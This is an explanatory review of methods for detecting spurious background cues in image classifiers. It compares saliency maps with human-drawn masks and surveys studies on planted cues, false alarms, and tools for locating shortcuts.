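| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
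| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

For landscapes, the drawings thus matched the network about as well as chance would predict. This does not show that the network was using the wrong part of the desert, because the participants' own drawings and ordinary gaze scored only 0.17 against each other on landscapes, compared with 0.57 on objects. Some people drew around nearly all the sand and others around a small patch of it. Together, their polygons covered an average of 60% of each landscape but only 14% of each object photo. When that much of the image is relevant, which 5% ranks highest is largely arbitrary.

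Cutting the maps to 5% seems to be part of the problem. When Müller and colleagues compared the full maps instead, Grad-CAM's correlation with the drawings was about the same for all three types of photo (0.55, 0.52 and 0.55).

A follow-up provides more direct evidence that a low match on landscapes can be harmless. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed 24 new participants only the top 5% of each photo, with the rest blacked out, and asked whether it matched a category name. For landscapes, response times did not really differ, averaging 974 milliseconds with the areas that other people had drawn and 987 with Grad-CAM's. In desert photos, for example, Grad-CAM had mostly selected different sand, but it was just as recognisable as desert. For objects, people responded faster with the drawn areas, taking 850 milliseconds compared with 980 for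 Grad-CAM's. The wrong category names came from all six categories, so many trials were easy, and a harder task might have revealed a difference for landscapes too.

Gaze was a more consistent standard than drawing for landscapes, with a score of 0.44 between the two gaze tasks. It was less suitable for objects, because people also looked at boats near the lighthouses, and some of the low scores for objects were due to the gaze maps. People can also recognise a scene without moving their eyes, so an area they didn't fixate on may still have been relevant. Müller and colleagues recommend manual selection when the relevant area is unambiguous and eye tracking when it isn't. They also warn against judging a type of human map by how well it matches the network, because that would be circular in a study meant to measure that match.

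The study covers only six categories and one network, and participants always drew their masks last, after seeing each photo twice. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat saliency outside a drawn mask as a warning sign in a category like "desert". It may be more useful to have annotators mark what shouldn't matter, such as a watermark or a parked car, because people will probably agree on that more easily than on which part of the sand is relevant.

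### Context that people use too

Using an object outline as the human explanation excludes the surroundings, even when they are evidence for the label. For example, a tower on a coastline is more likely to be a lighthouse, and the healthy skin around a lesion can be useful context.

People leave out context when the task steers them towards the object. The Dresden researchers describe a 2019 experiment by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which participants ranked 50 pieces of each image by relevance and put the pieces of the object first. New participants then saw the pieces one at a time, and they needed fewer to name the category when a network had chosen the order than when people had, because the network had also ranked some of the surroundings highly. If those human rankings had been used as masks, the network would have lost points for using information that also helps people.

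Whether context is acceptable depends on where the model will be used. A lighthouse classifier can rely on coastline to sort holiday photos, but not to find lighthouses in cities. Someone who knows the intended use should decide which context is acceptable before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the model used.

A developer can show how accepting context affects the score by using two masks, one of the object alone and one that adds the permitted context. Suppose saliency coverage is 0.40 for the lighthouse and 0.75 for the lighthouse plus coastline. Then 35% of the salient region is on context the developer has accepted, and 25% is outside both masks. With only the larger mask, a model that ignored the lighthouse and used only the coastline could get perfect saliency coverage.

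### When annotators disagree

People who agree on which part of an image matters will still outline it differently, so the comparison needs a rule for combining their masks. For the lung scans, up to four radiologists marked each nodule, and Zhang and colleagues kept the area that at least half of them had included. The choice of rule can change the score a lot. Suppose 60 pixels were marked by all four radiologists, 100 by at least two, and 160 by at least one. A salient region identical to the 100-pixel area has an overlap of 1.00 under the half rule, 0.60 if the mask includes only the pixels that all four marked, and 0.63 if it includes every pixel that anyone marked.

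Agreement between people also helps interpret the model's score. If two annotators' masks typically overlap by 0.50, a model that scores 0.45 does about as well as a person. This comparison requires the individual masks, which many datasets don't provide. A combined mask can also hide a shared bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their human masks for gender and for natural and urban scenes may be biased, even though annotators assessed the images independently.

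Disagreement is also a problem for ratings. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected five ratings for each explanation on questions such as whether it matched how the rater would explain the predicted class. The ratings differed so much that the researchers used the most common one. They then trained a program, built on a vision-language model, to predict the ratings for new explanations. This saves money, but the program will presumably also copy the raters' mistakes, including any leniency towards background.

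### Masks from a model instead of people

Bang and colleagues suggest generating masks with segmentation or object-localisation models where no human masks exist, and annotating images manually in high-stakes fields such as medical imaging.

In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) trained classifiers using masks from WeCLIP+, a vision-language model that highlights the part of an image that matches a written prompt. They penalized each classifier when its saliency map differed from the mask. In one experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey patch at its edge that revealed the digit during training. An ordinary network reached 52.8% test accuracy, while the network trained with automatic masks reached 96.2%. Three methods that rely on human annotation reached between 97.2% and 99.0%.

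The result is promising, but it doesn't show that such masks would expose an unknown cue. Yang and colleagues prompted the mask-making model with "digit" for the object and with terms including "corner", "patch" and "corner patch" for the background, so their prompts named the planted cue. The images were also very simple, and the researchers used the masks to train classifiers rather than to audit finished ones. In their other test, the cue was the colour of the digit, so it wasn't a background cue.

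They also warn that the vision-language model may introduce biases. For an audit, the worst case is a bias that the model shares with the classifier. If both have learned from photos in which streetcars always stand on rails, the mask for "streetcar" may include the rails, and a classifier that depends on them will get a high score. This worry is realistic, because objects that usually occur together accounted for a third of the cues in the 2025 SpuriVerse tests of vision-language models. A developer who uses automatic masks should have people check a sample of them, especially for objects that usually appear next to the one in the label.

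## Does the comparison catch background cues, including ones nobody suspected?

Researchers can test the comparison by planting a cue, training one model that relies on it and another that doesn't, and checking whether their scores differ. Bang and colleagues did this twice in 2024. Both times, the model that relied on the cue scored far lower than the other, although it would have looked slightly better on an ordinary test set.

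### A coloured square and a hair colour

For one test, the researchers added a 5 by 5 pixel coloured square to the top-left corner of every image in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In one version, each digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and orange for 1, while in the other the colours were random. They trained the same small network on each version and compared its Vanilla Gradients maps with the pixels that made up the digit.

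| | Trained with random colours | Trained with matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images with matching colours | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy on images with random colours | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Pointing hits on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Average overlap with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Pointing hits on the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Average overlap with the square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

A developer whose test images all had matching colours would have preferred the model that relied on the square, because it was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. The model's low score for pointing hits on the digit would have revealed this reliance, and computing that score takes only masks of the digits. Computing the scores for the square requires already knowing about the square. Bang and colleagues used those scores to confirm why the digit score was low.

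The second test used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photos, and asked models to tell whether the person was smiling. The researchers kept only people with black or blond hair, in equal numbers, and selected the photos so that black-haired people were usually smiling and blond people usually were not. Photos that fit this pattern outnumbered the exceptions by 100 to 1 in the training data and by 10 to 1 in the test data. A model that looked only at hair colour would get 10 out of 11 test photos right, or 91%. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on balanced data. They scored both models by comparing their Grad-CAM heatmaps with a region around the mouth.

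| | Trained on balanced data | Trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the biased test set | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Pointing hits on the mouth | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| Average overlap with the mouth | 0.175 | 0.005 |

The biased model was right more than 99% of the time on the two common combinations of hair and expression, but only 15% and 47% of the time on the two rare ones. In the example maps, it often highlighted hair or an eyebrow. (Hair is a background cue here if the region to be classified is the face.)

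Bang and colleagues' conclusion that the biased model "never relies on the features of the mouth" is too strong. The model scored 66.2% on the balanced test set, where using only hair colour would give 50%. It must therefore have used some information about the smile, either from the mouth or from elsewhere on the face. Similarly, the digit model that relied on the square got 46.1% right with random colours, when colour alone would have given about 10%. Pointing hits record only the single most salient pixel, so they can make a model that uses a cue most of the time look like one that uses nothing else.

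### Where would the cutoff have been?

In both tests, the researchers had a clean model for comparison. A developer usually has only the model they are about to deploy, so they must judge whether its score is low without knowing what a clean model would have scored.

A handwritten digit typically fills 10% to 20% of an MNIST image, so a pixel picked at random would be a hit with the same probability. The model that relied on the square had a hit rate of 4.8%, so a developer who had decided in advance to investigate any model scoring below chance would have caught it. The overlap is less clear evidence. If the digit and the salient region each cover 15% of the image, chance overlap is about 0.08, and the model's 0.087 is no worse than that.

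Choosing a cutoff is harder for the smile test. Requiring the most salient pixel to fall on the mouth in at least 50% of photos would have rejected even the clean model, whose most salient pixel was outside the mouth in 73.7% of them. Any cutoff between 0% and 26% would have separated these two models, but it would not have worked for the next clean model. The researchers also trained the three smile classifiers from the previous section on the balanced data, and their hit rates on the mouth ranged from 84.0% for model A to 0.2% for model B, almost the same score as the biased model. The mouth masks in that experiment came from a different source, but this is unlikely to explain so wide a range.

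Comparing the scores with chance doesn't distinguish model B from the biased model. If the mouth fills 2% of the photo, for example, both score below chance. Using a mask of the whole face might have distinguished them, since model B's most salient pixel was on the skin in 100.0% of photos, but Bang and colleagues report only mouth scores for the biased model.

The three copies also show that one pair of models can't establish much. The biased model and its clean counterpart differed by 26 percentage points, but two clean models with the same training differed by 84. To estimate how reliably the comparison catches a cue, researchers would have to train many models of each kind and count how often the scores overlap.

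### Two meanings of "unknown"

Bang and colleagues say their method finds spurious cues without anyone having to guess them in advance. This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who concluded in 2022 that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue someone already suspects, but are ineffective when the cue is unknown.

They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To recreate her situation, they trained models on three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

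The researchers then used an intervention test to establish which models relied on the cue. They took images without the cue that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction changed to that class. They classed a model as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. This is a strength of the study because the researchers knew what each model relied on without trusting a saliency map.

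They tested Vanilla Gradients and three related methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They compared pairs of maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used it for three measures:

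- The known-cue measure (K-SSD) takes an image with the cue and compares the spurious model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the method finds a cue that is in the image.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) takes an image without the cue and compares the spurious model's map with a clean model's map. A high value means that a person looking at such images would have nothing to notice.
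- The false alarm measure (FAM) takes an image with the cue and compares the same two models' maps. A high value means that the clean model's map looks like that of a model that relies on the cue. In a variant, FAM-GT, the clean model's map is compared with the ideal map.

These are the results for Vanilla Gradients with the tag and the blur:

| Measure | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
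|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | – | – | – |

When the tag was in the image and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted it fairly well. Guided Backprop did best, with values from 0.76 to 0.88. But the maps also seemed to highlight the tag when the model didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag isn't proof of reliance. For the dogs, the clean models' gradient maps matched the ideal "tag only" map slightly better than the spurious models' maps did (0.76 against 0.71).

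The maps largely failed to show reliance on the blur, even in images that contained it. This result needs some caution because the paper lists values of 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays in its main blur results, but 0.49 to 0.92 in an appendix for what appears to be the same comparison.

The conclusion about unknown cues rests on the cause-for-concern measure (CCM), but the reported values are hard to reconcile with the text. For three of the four methods, CCM with the tag was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. So the spurious and clean models' maps of cue-free images did look different. Only Guided Backprop, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps that were much alike. However, an engineer couldn't infer a hidden cue from a difference alone, because two clean models can also produce different maps, as models A and B did for smiles. An engineer with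 only one model also has nothing to compare its maps with.

"Unknown cue" also has a different meaning in each paper. Adebayo and colleagues assume that someone who doesn't know the cue will look only at images without it. In Bang and colleagues' experiments, the analyst doesn't know the cue either, but every digit in the test set has a coloured square. Images can easily contain a cue that nobody suspects, so both sets of findings can be correct for the situations tested.

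### Two hundred people rate a model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV results, which measure how sensitive a class is to a user-supplied concept, such as "tag". The table gives the median ratings.

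| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw TCAV results rejected the spurious model, and only when warned. TCAV had an advantage because somebody had already named the concept to test.

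Still, people who had no warning rated the spurious model lower when they saw SmoothGrad maps (3) than when they saw only its predictions (4), and the paper marks this result as statistically significant. The maps made people less confident but didn't convince them that anything was wrong. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether to deploy the model.

The paper calls the participants practitioners, but only 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Experts might do better. In the wolf and husky experiment, nearly all the graduate students mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations, though snow is an easier cue to think of.

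### Which of these problems affect a computed score?

Adebayo and colleagues had participants read individual maps, and their measures compared maps with each other or with an ideal map. They did not test the comparison with human masks, but some of their findings still apply to a score computed that way, because it uses the same kind of maps.

The user study is the least relevant, because a program doesn't have to recognise a tag or judge whether it matters. Every salient pixel outside the mask lowers saliency coverage, and the program can check thousands of images without fatigue. But a low score shows only that something outside the mask is salient. Someone then has to look at the maps to work out what it is, and will have the same difficulties with them as the study's participants.

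The false alarms matter more. If a clean model ignores a tag but its map highlights it, saliency coverage falls in every image with a tag. Averaging doesn't remove this error because it is consistent. A developer could reject a sound model, or spend weeks collecting new data to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

It is unclear how common such false alarms would be, because with the same saliency method, the clean digit model's most salient pixel was in the coloured square in 0.0% of images. The training data may explain the difference. Every training image for the clean digit model contained a square whose colour predicted nothing, so the model could learn to ignore squares. The clean models in the 2022 study had probably not been trained on images with tags, which the researchers pasted in later, and a sharp new shape may produce large gradients whether or not it changes the prediction. If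 this is right, false alarms will be less of a problem for a tag that is common in all classes of the training data than for one that first appears in the test images.

The result for blur also applies here. If a model relies on a blurred background and the map doesn't show it, the salient region may lie on the object, in which case the score will look normal. The mask can't correct this, because the error is in the map. A good score therefore can't rule out blur or any other cue that the saliency method tends to miss.

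Cue-free images are less of a problem for a computed score than for an engineer who looks at a few maps. A test set from the same collection as the training set will usually contain the cue too, and a program that scores every image will include the images that have it. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone confirming a suspected cue to use images that contain it and to compute the map for the class that the cue predicts. A program that explains each predicted class will usually compute that map automatically, because a model that relies on the cue usually predicts the cue's class when the cue is present.

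The program can't avoid dilution, where the average hit rate hides a cue that affects only some images. In the digit experiment every image had a square and every digit had its own colour, but in the 2022 experiments the cue belonged to one class. Suppose there are five equally common classes, and the hit rate is normally 70% but drops to 5% in the class with the tag. The average is then 57%, which a developer might easily accept. If only 2% of all images have the tag, the average is 68.7%. The scores for each class would reveal the first case but probably not the second, where the developer would have to notice a small group of very low scores in the histogram.

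The claim that the comparison needs no prior knowledge is partly right. Nobody has to name the cue, but someone must know which region is relevant, and the smile classifiers show that this isn't always obvious. The cue must also be in the images and lie outside the mask, and the saliency method must be able to show it. Bang and colleagues placed the square away from the digit so that the maps could distinguish the two.

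### Can a program see what people miss?

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the pessimistic conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asking whether the maps contain any information about an unknown cue, even if people can't see it.

To find out, they replaced the human reader with a classifier. It receives a single explanation and has to answer whether it came from a spurious model or a clean one. The steps for each cue were:

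1. Train 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones, each from a different random start.
2. Use 70 models of each kind to produce explanations, and train the classifier on them.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new images, produced by the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test. A score of 50% is no better than guessing and suggests that the explanations contain no usable information about the cue.

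The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of spurious and clean explanations, the label carries one bit of information. The lowest loss that any classifier could reach, measured in bits, is

lowest loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. A real classifier also has an extra loss from its own imperfections. In practice this was too large to ignore, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

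The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for maps from Integrated Gradients.

| Dataset and cue | Cue's class, cue in image | Cue's class, no cue | Other classes, cue in image | Other classes, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
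| dSprites, square | 90.2% | 83.7% | 91.6% | 59.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 95.8% | 90.1% | 87.0% | 68.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 87.2% | 85.7% | 68.2% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Every score is above 50%, even for images that neither contain the cue nor belong to its class. On 3dshapes the classifier was almost never wrong. Cardozo and colleagues say these maps had no obvious feature that a person could have used to tell the models apart.

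They also found that the measures of Adebayo and colleagues barely distinguished pure noise from ideal heat maps. Artificial maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD and 0.996 on both CCM and FAM, while ideal maps scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990. The classifier, by contrast, scored 82.3% with the ideal maps and 51.2% with the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, so the two teams must have scaled their maps or computed the similarity differently. Because the values depend a lot on such details, it is unsafe to interpret them with a fixed rule of thumb.

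The reply shows that the maps contain information, but it doesn't give a developer a way to find an unknown cue. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 models, knowing which were spurious, and all the spurious ones relied on the same planted cue. A developer who could produce such a collection would already know the cue. The datasets are also extremely simple, and the same signal may not exist in photos or X-rays.

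A comparison with human masks is even less certain to pick up the signal. The ideal maps highlight exactly what each model should be using, and with them the classifier scored only 49.2% on images from other classes without the cue. This is expected, because both kinds of model should be using the shape on those images. With real maps it scored between 59% and 100%. The extra information must therefore come from something other than which object the model relies on, such as the texture or strength of the maps. Overlap and pointing hits measure only where the salient pixels are, so they would miss most such differences.

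### When the cue is missing from the test images

A test set sometimes lacks the cue, for instance because a careful developer collected it at another hospital or cropped out the tags. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photos of sheep. The test photos had no square, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows. Yet a Grad-CAM map for one of the misclassified photos mainly highlighted the sheep.

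A map like this scores well on every measure in the comparison. The most salient pixel is on the animal, and saliency coverage is high. This happens because Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of the network's feature maps. Suppose that one feature map responds to wool and has a weight of 1, another responds to red squares and has a weight of 10, and each has a value of 1 wherever its pattern appears. In a training photo, the sum is 1 on the sheep and 10 on the red square in the corner, so the corner dominates. In a test photo without the square, the second feature map is zero everywhere, so only the sheep is left. Software usually rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, which makes the sheep look as decisive as the square did.

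The network wrongly answers "cow" partly because the square is missing, and a map of the positive evidence in the photo can't show the effect of a missing square.

LIME has the same limitation, since greying out an empty corner changes very little. Vanilla Gradients could in principle do better, because a small change in the corner might affect the output even when the corner is empty. For a purely linear model, the gradient is the same for every image, so the cue's position would show up in all the maps. In a neural network, however, the units that detect the square are often switched off when there is no square. In the most common design, a switched-off unit passes no gradient back, so the cue's position may show up only faintly or not at all.

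The sheep example is compatible with the results from Cardozo and colleagues, whose classifier recognised spurious models from cue-free images of the cue's class 84% to 100% of the time. A map can differ from a clean model's map in ways that a trained classifier detects and still have its highest values on the sheep. The CCM values between 0.32 and 0.42 also fit this explanation, since the maps differ but not in a way that points to a cue. The evidence from the sheep is thin, because Bacha and George show only one Grad-CAM map, from one network. That map illustrates a failure that the method's formula predicts, but we can't tell from it how often the failure happens.

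The developer in this example would still have had a warning from the test accuracy, because the network misclassified many of the sheep without the square. A drop in accuracy on a test set from a different source is a good reason to suspect a cue. Each check can therefore catch some cues that the other misses. The maps may reveal a cue that is in the test images and keeps accuracy high, and a drop in accuracy can point to a cue that is missing from those images and so may not show up in the maps.

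Another experiment by Bacha and George shows that a cue can escape both. They trained small networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of training dog photos with a coloured square from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks soon began to mistake ships with a square for dogs, but they still recognised dogs without a square until nearly all the training dogs had one. Over a wide range of shares, then, a test set without squares would have shown good accuracy, and probably normal maps, for a network that mistook ships with a square for dogs.

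A simple precaution is to score the training images as well as the test images. A network can learn a cue only from images that contain it, so the cue should appear in the training set even if it is missing from the test set. Bacha and George use a more elaborate method that traces a prediction back to regions of particular training photos, which led them to the square in the sheep experiment. An ordinary saliency map of a training photo would probably have highlighted the square too, although they don't report one.

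Scoring the training images requires human masks for them, or at least for a random sample from each class. It can also miss cues. Many developers start from a network that someone else trained on a much larger collection, as Bacha and George did for the sheep, and a cue the network picked up there may not appear in any of the developer's images.

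## Once the score is low, how do you find out what the model is using?

A low score doesn't show whether the salient pixels outside the human mask are on snow or on a watermark. The developer still has to work out what the salient regions have in common, then check whether changing that feature changes the model's output.

An obvious first step is to sort the images by saliency coverage and look at the lowest ones. This works if the cue is conspicuous and common. For harder cases, researchers have automated part of the inspection. Their methods differ mainly in what the developer has to supply, which ranges from only the saliency maps to a suspected attribute and two extra models.

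### Looking for patterns across many maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, grouped similar maps together:

1. Compute a saliency map for each image. They used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.
2. Shrink the maps so that small differences disappear.
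3. Run a clustering algorithm that puts maps with a similar layout into the same group.
4. Have a person look at images from each group and work out what the salient regions show.

On the PASCAL VOC photos, this exposed a classifier that used a watermark to recognise horses. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) reports that the watermark was in about 20% of the horse training images. If the dataset's 20 classes were equally common, these watermarked images would make up 1% of the total. A cue this rare hardly affects an average score, but it can still form its own group.

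Clustering compares where the salient pixels are, and it has no information about what they show. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark that moves from corner to corner would probably end up in several groups. Their own method, Segment Attribution Tables, sorts saliency by the name of the region instead. A segmentation model divides each image into named segments, such as "mane" or "watermark", and a program computes

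mean saliency of a segment = (sum of the map's values in the segment) / (number of pixels in the segment)

It then ranks the segments within each image and averages the values or ranks over all images.

A segment's average saliency depends on how the program treats images that lack the segment. Suppose a watermark appears in a fifth of the images and has a mean saliency of 0.010 in those images. If the program counts the other images as zero, the mean falls to 0.002, and the watermark may rank below segments that matter less but appear in every image. Averaging only over the images that contain the segment is therefore better for finding rare cues.

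To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photos. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once it was on about 15% of the zebra photos. Even with watermarks on 25% of them, accuracy on test images with and without the watermark differed by only 3.6 percentage points. In the most extreme case the difference was 50 points, because the network answered "zebra" whenever there was a watermark and "horse" whenever there wasn't.

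The test made the watermark easier to find than it would normally be, because the researchers gave the segmentation model a list of 12 names to look for and "watermark" was one of them. Without such a list, the model might miss a faint tag. Cues such as blur or a colour cast have no segment at all. Hinns and Martens also tried the tables on scenery, using a dataset whose training photos deliberately pair each action with one setting, such as climbing with rock walls. For climbing, diving and fishing, they compared a network trained on those photos with a less biased one. The person was the most influential segment in only one of the six resulting tables.

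### Starting from a suspected attribute

Sometimes the developer already suspects an attribute but doesn't know where in the image the model finds it. For example, a model that predicts hair colour may be using the person's gender because most blond people in its training data were women. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares the model under audit with two others:

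1. Train a reference model for the same task on data in which the attribute and the label are balanced.
2. Train an attribute model on the same balanced data to predict the attribute, here gender.
3. Compute saliency maps from all three models for every test image. Divide each map into a grid and rank the cells by their mean saliency.
4. Take each cell's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per model.
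5. Use linear regression to remove whatever the reference model's ranking predicts from the other two rankings, then correlate what is left.

The result is a partial correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A high value means that where the audited model departs from the reference model, it tends to favour the same regions as the attribute model. Multiplying the two remainders cell by cell shows which cells contribute most.

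In the hair-colour experiment, the training data had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. Across all tasks, including those with medical scans, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation for faces fell and eventually became negative. For the biased models, the cells that contributed most were in the lower part of the face, which is irrelevant to hair colour.

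OSCAR needs no human masks, but it needs a labeled attribute, so it can't find a cue that nobody has thought of. The images must also be roughly aligned, because the method assumes that a given cell shows the same thing in every image. This is true of cropped faces but not of ordinary holiday photos. If the balanced reference model also uses the cue, the regression removes part of what the developer is looking for.

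Taking the median over the dataset also hides cues that affect only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the comparison separately for each image. This gives two maps per image, one of the cells that link the model to the attribute and one of the cells that link it to the reference model. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard algorithm, then breaks all these maps into eight recurring patterns and calculates how strongly each image expresses each pattern. You can then look at the images that express a pattern most strongly and check how often the model gets them wrong.

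For one pattern in the face photos, the model misclassified nine of the top ten images. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed blond people, so the pattern pointed to blond men, the rare combination on which the model fails. The patterns also helped predict errors on new images. On every dataset, the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors.

A highlighted cell in the maps may be one that neither model used much. Each cell's contribution is the product of two remainders, which is positive when both models rank the cell higher than expected, but also when both rank it lower. The method also divides images into a fixed grid, so it can separate a few typical positions of a cue but won't group them as one cue.

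### Models that can only be queried

All these methods need saliency maps, and most saliency methods need access to the network's internals. A developer who buys a classifier as an online service may get only a list of probabilities. UNBOX, from Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, searches for descriptions of images that such a classifier assigns to a chosen class:

1. Start with a general description, such as "a picture of a bird".
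2. Have an image generator draw it, and record the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class.
3. Give a language model the description and a short text on whether the probability is rising or falling. It suggests changes, and a second call to the language model rewrites the description.
4. Repeat for up to 1,000 rounds. Test individual words from the best descriptions separately, by generating an image from each word alone.

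The search often led to water, waves and marine animals for an ImageNet classifier's "snorkel" class. The researchers also tried it on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. A vision-language model then described the successful images, and the typical terms included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds.

Carnemolla and colleagues used these terms to sort the training images and retrain a classifier. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the true background labels. The terms were good enough to separate the groups, but the retraining used the original training images, which a customer with only query access wouldn't have.

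A high probability for a generated image doesn't show which part of the image mattered. For example, a generator asked for waves and fish may add a diver with a snorkel. Testing single words reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The search can also miss cues that are hard to put into words, such as the dense foliage behind howler monkeys. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so one class can take over four hours.

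### Labelling features instead of images

Human masks mark where the object is, but someone has to draw one for every image. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) instead asked people whether a given visual pattern was part of the object. A person can answer after seeing a few examples, and the answer applies to many more images.

The patterns come from inside a ResNet-50 network, which reduces each image to 2,048 numbers, called neural features, just before it computes the class scores. Each feature tends to respond to some visual pattern, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of the features. The researchers chose an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on images altered to cause mistakes, because people can more often recognise what the features of such networks respond to.

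To decide which features matter for a class, they average each feature over the training images that the network assigns to that class and multiply by its weight:

importance of a feature for a class = mean value of the feature × its weight for the class

A feature with a mean of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 thus adds 0.4 to the class score on average. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the five most important features for each class.
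2. For each feature, find the five images assigned to the class in which its value is highest. Show them to five crowd workers, with heat maps of where the feature responds and copies of the images altered to amplify it. The altered copies help when a heat map covers two things, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it.
3. Ask whether the pattern is part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers choose the main object, the feature is "core". Otherwise it is "spurious".
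4. Take the 65 images of the class in which the feature's value is highest, about 5% of the class, and use its heat maps as masks for the pattern.

The fourth step assumes that the feature responds to the same thing in all 65 images. To check this, Singla and Feizi showed workers the five of those images with the highest values and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said that both sets of heat maps focused on the same pattern.

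Those 160 features came from 1,160 that workers had labelled in 232 ImageNet classes. Ninety-three classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes:

| | 232 classes (2021) | All 1,000 classes (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Features labelled | 1,160 | 5,000 |
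| Spurious features | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with only spurious features among the five | 3 | 15 |

The larger study repeated the check with 260 images per feature, and the labels passed less often for spurious features (87%) than for core ones (96%).

The 357 classes don't necessarily have a fault, because both papers count everything that isn't part of the object as spurious, including context that people would accept. A flame is spurious for "matchstick", though Singla and colleagues acknowledge that it is useful evidence when the glare hides the match. Another feature, which seems to respond to mountains, is spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Whether a marmot classifier may use mountains depends on where people will use the classifier.

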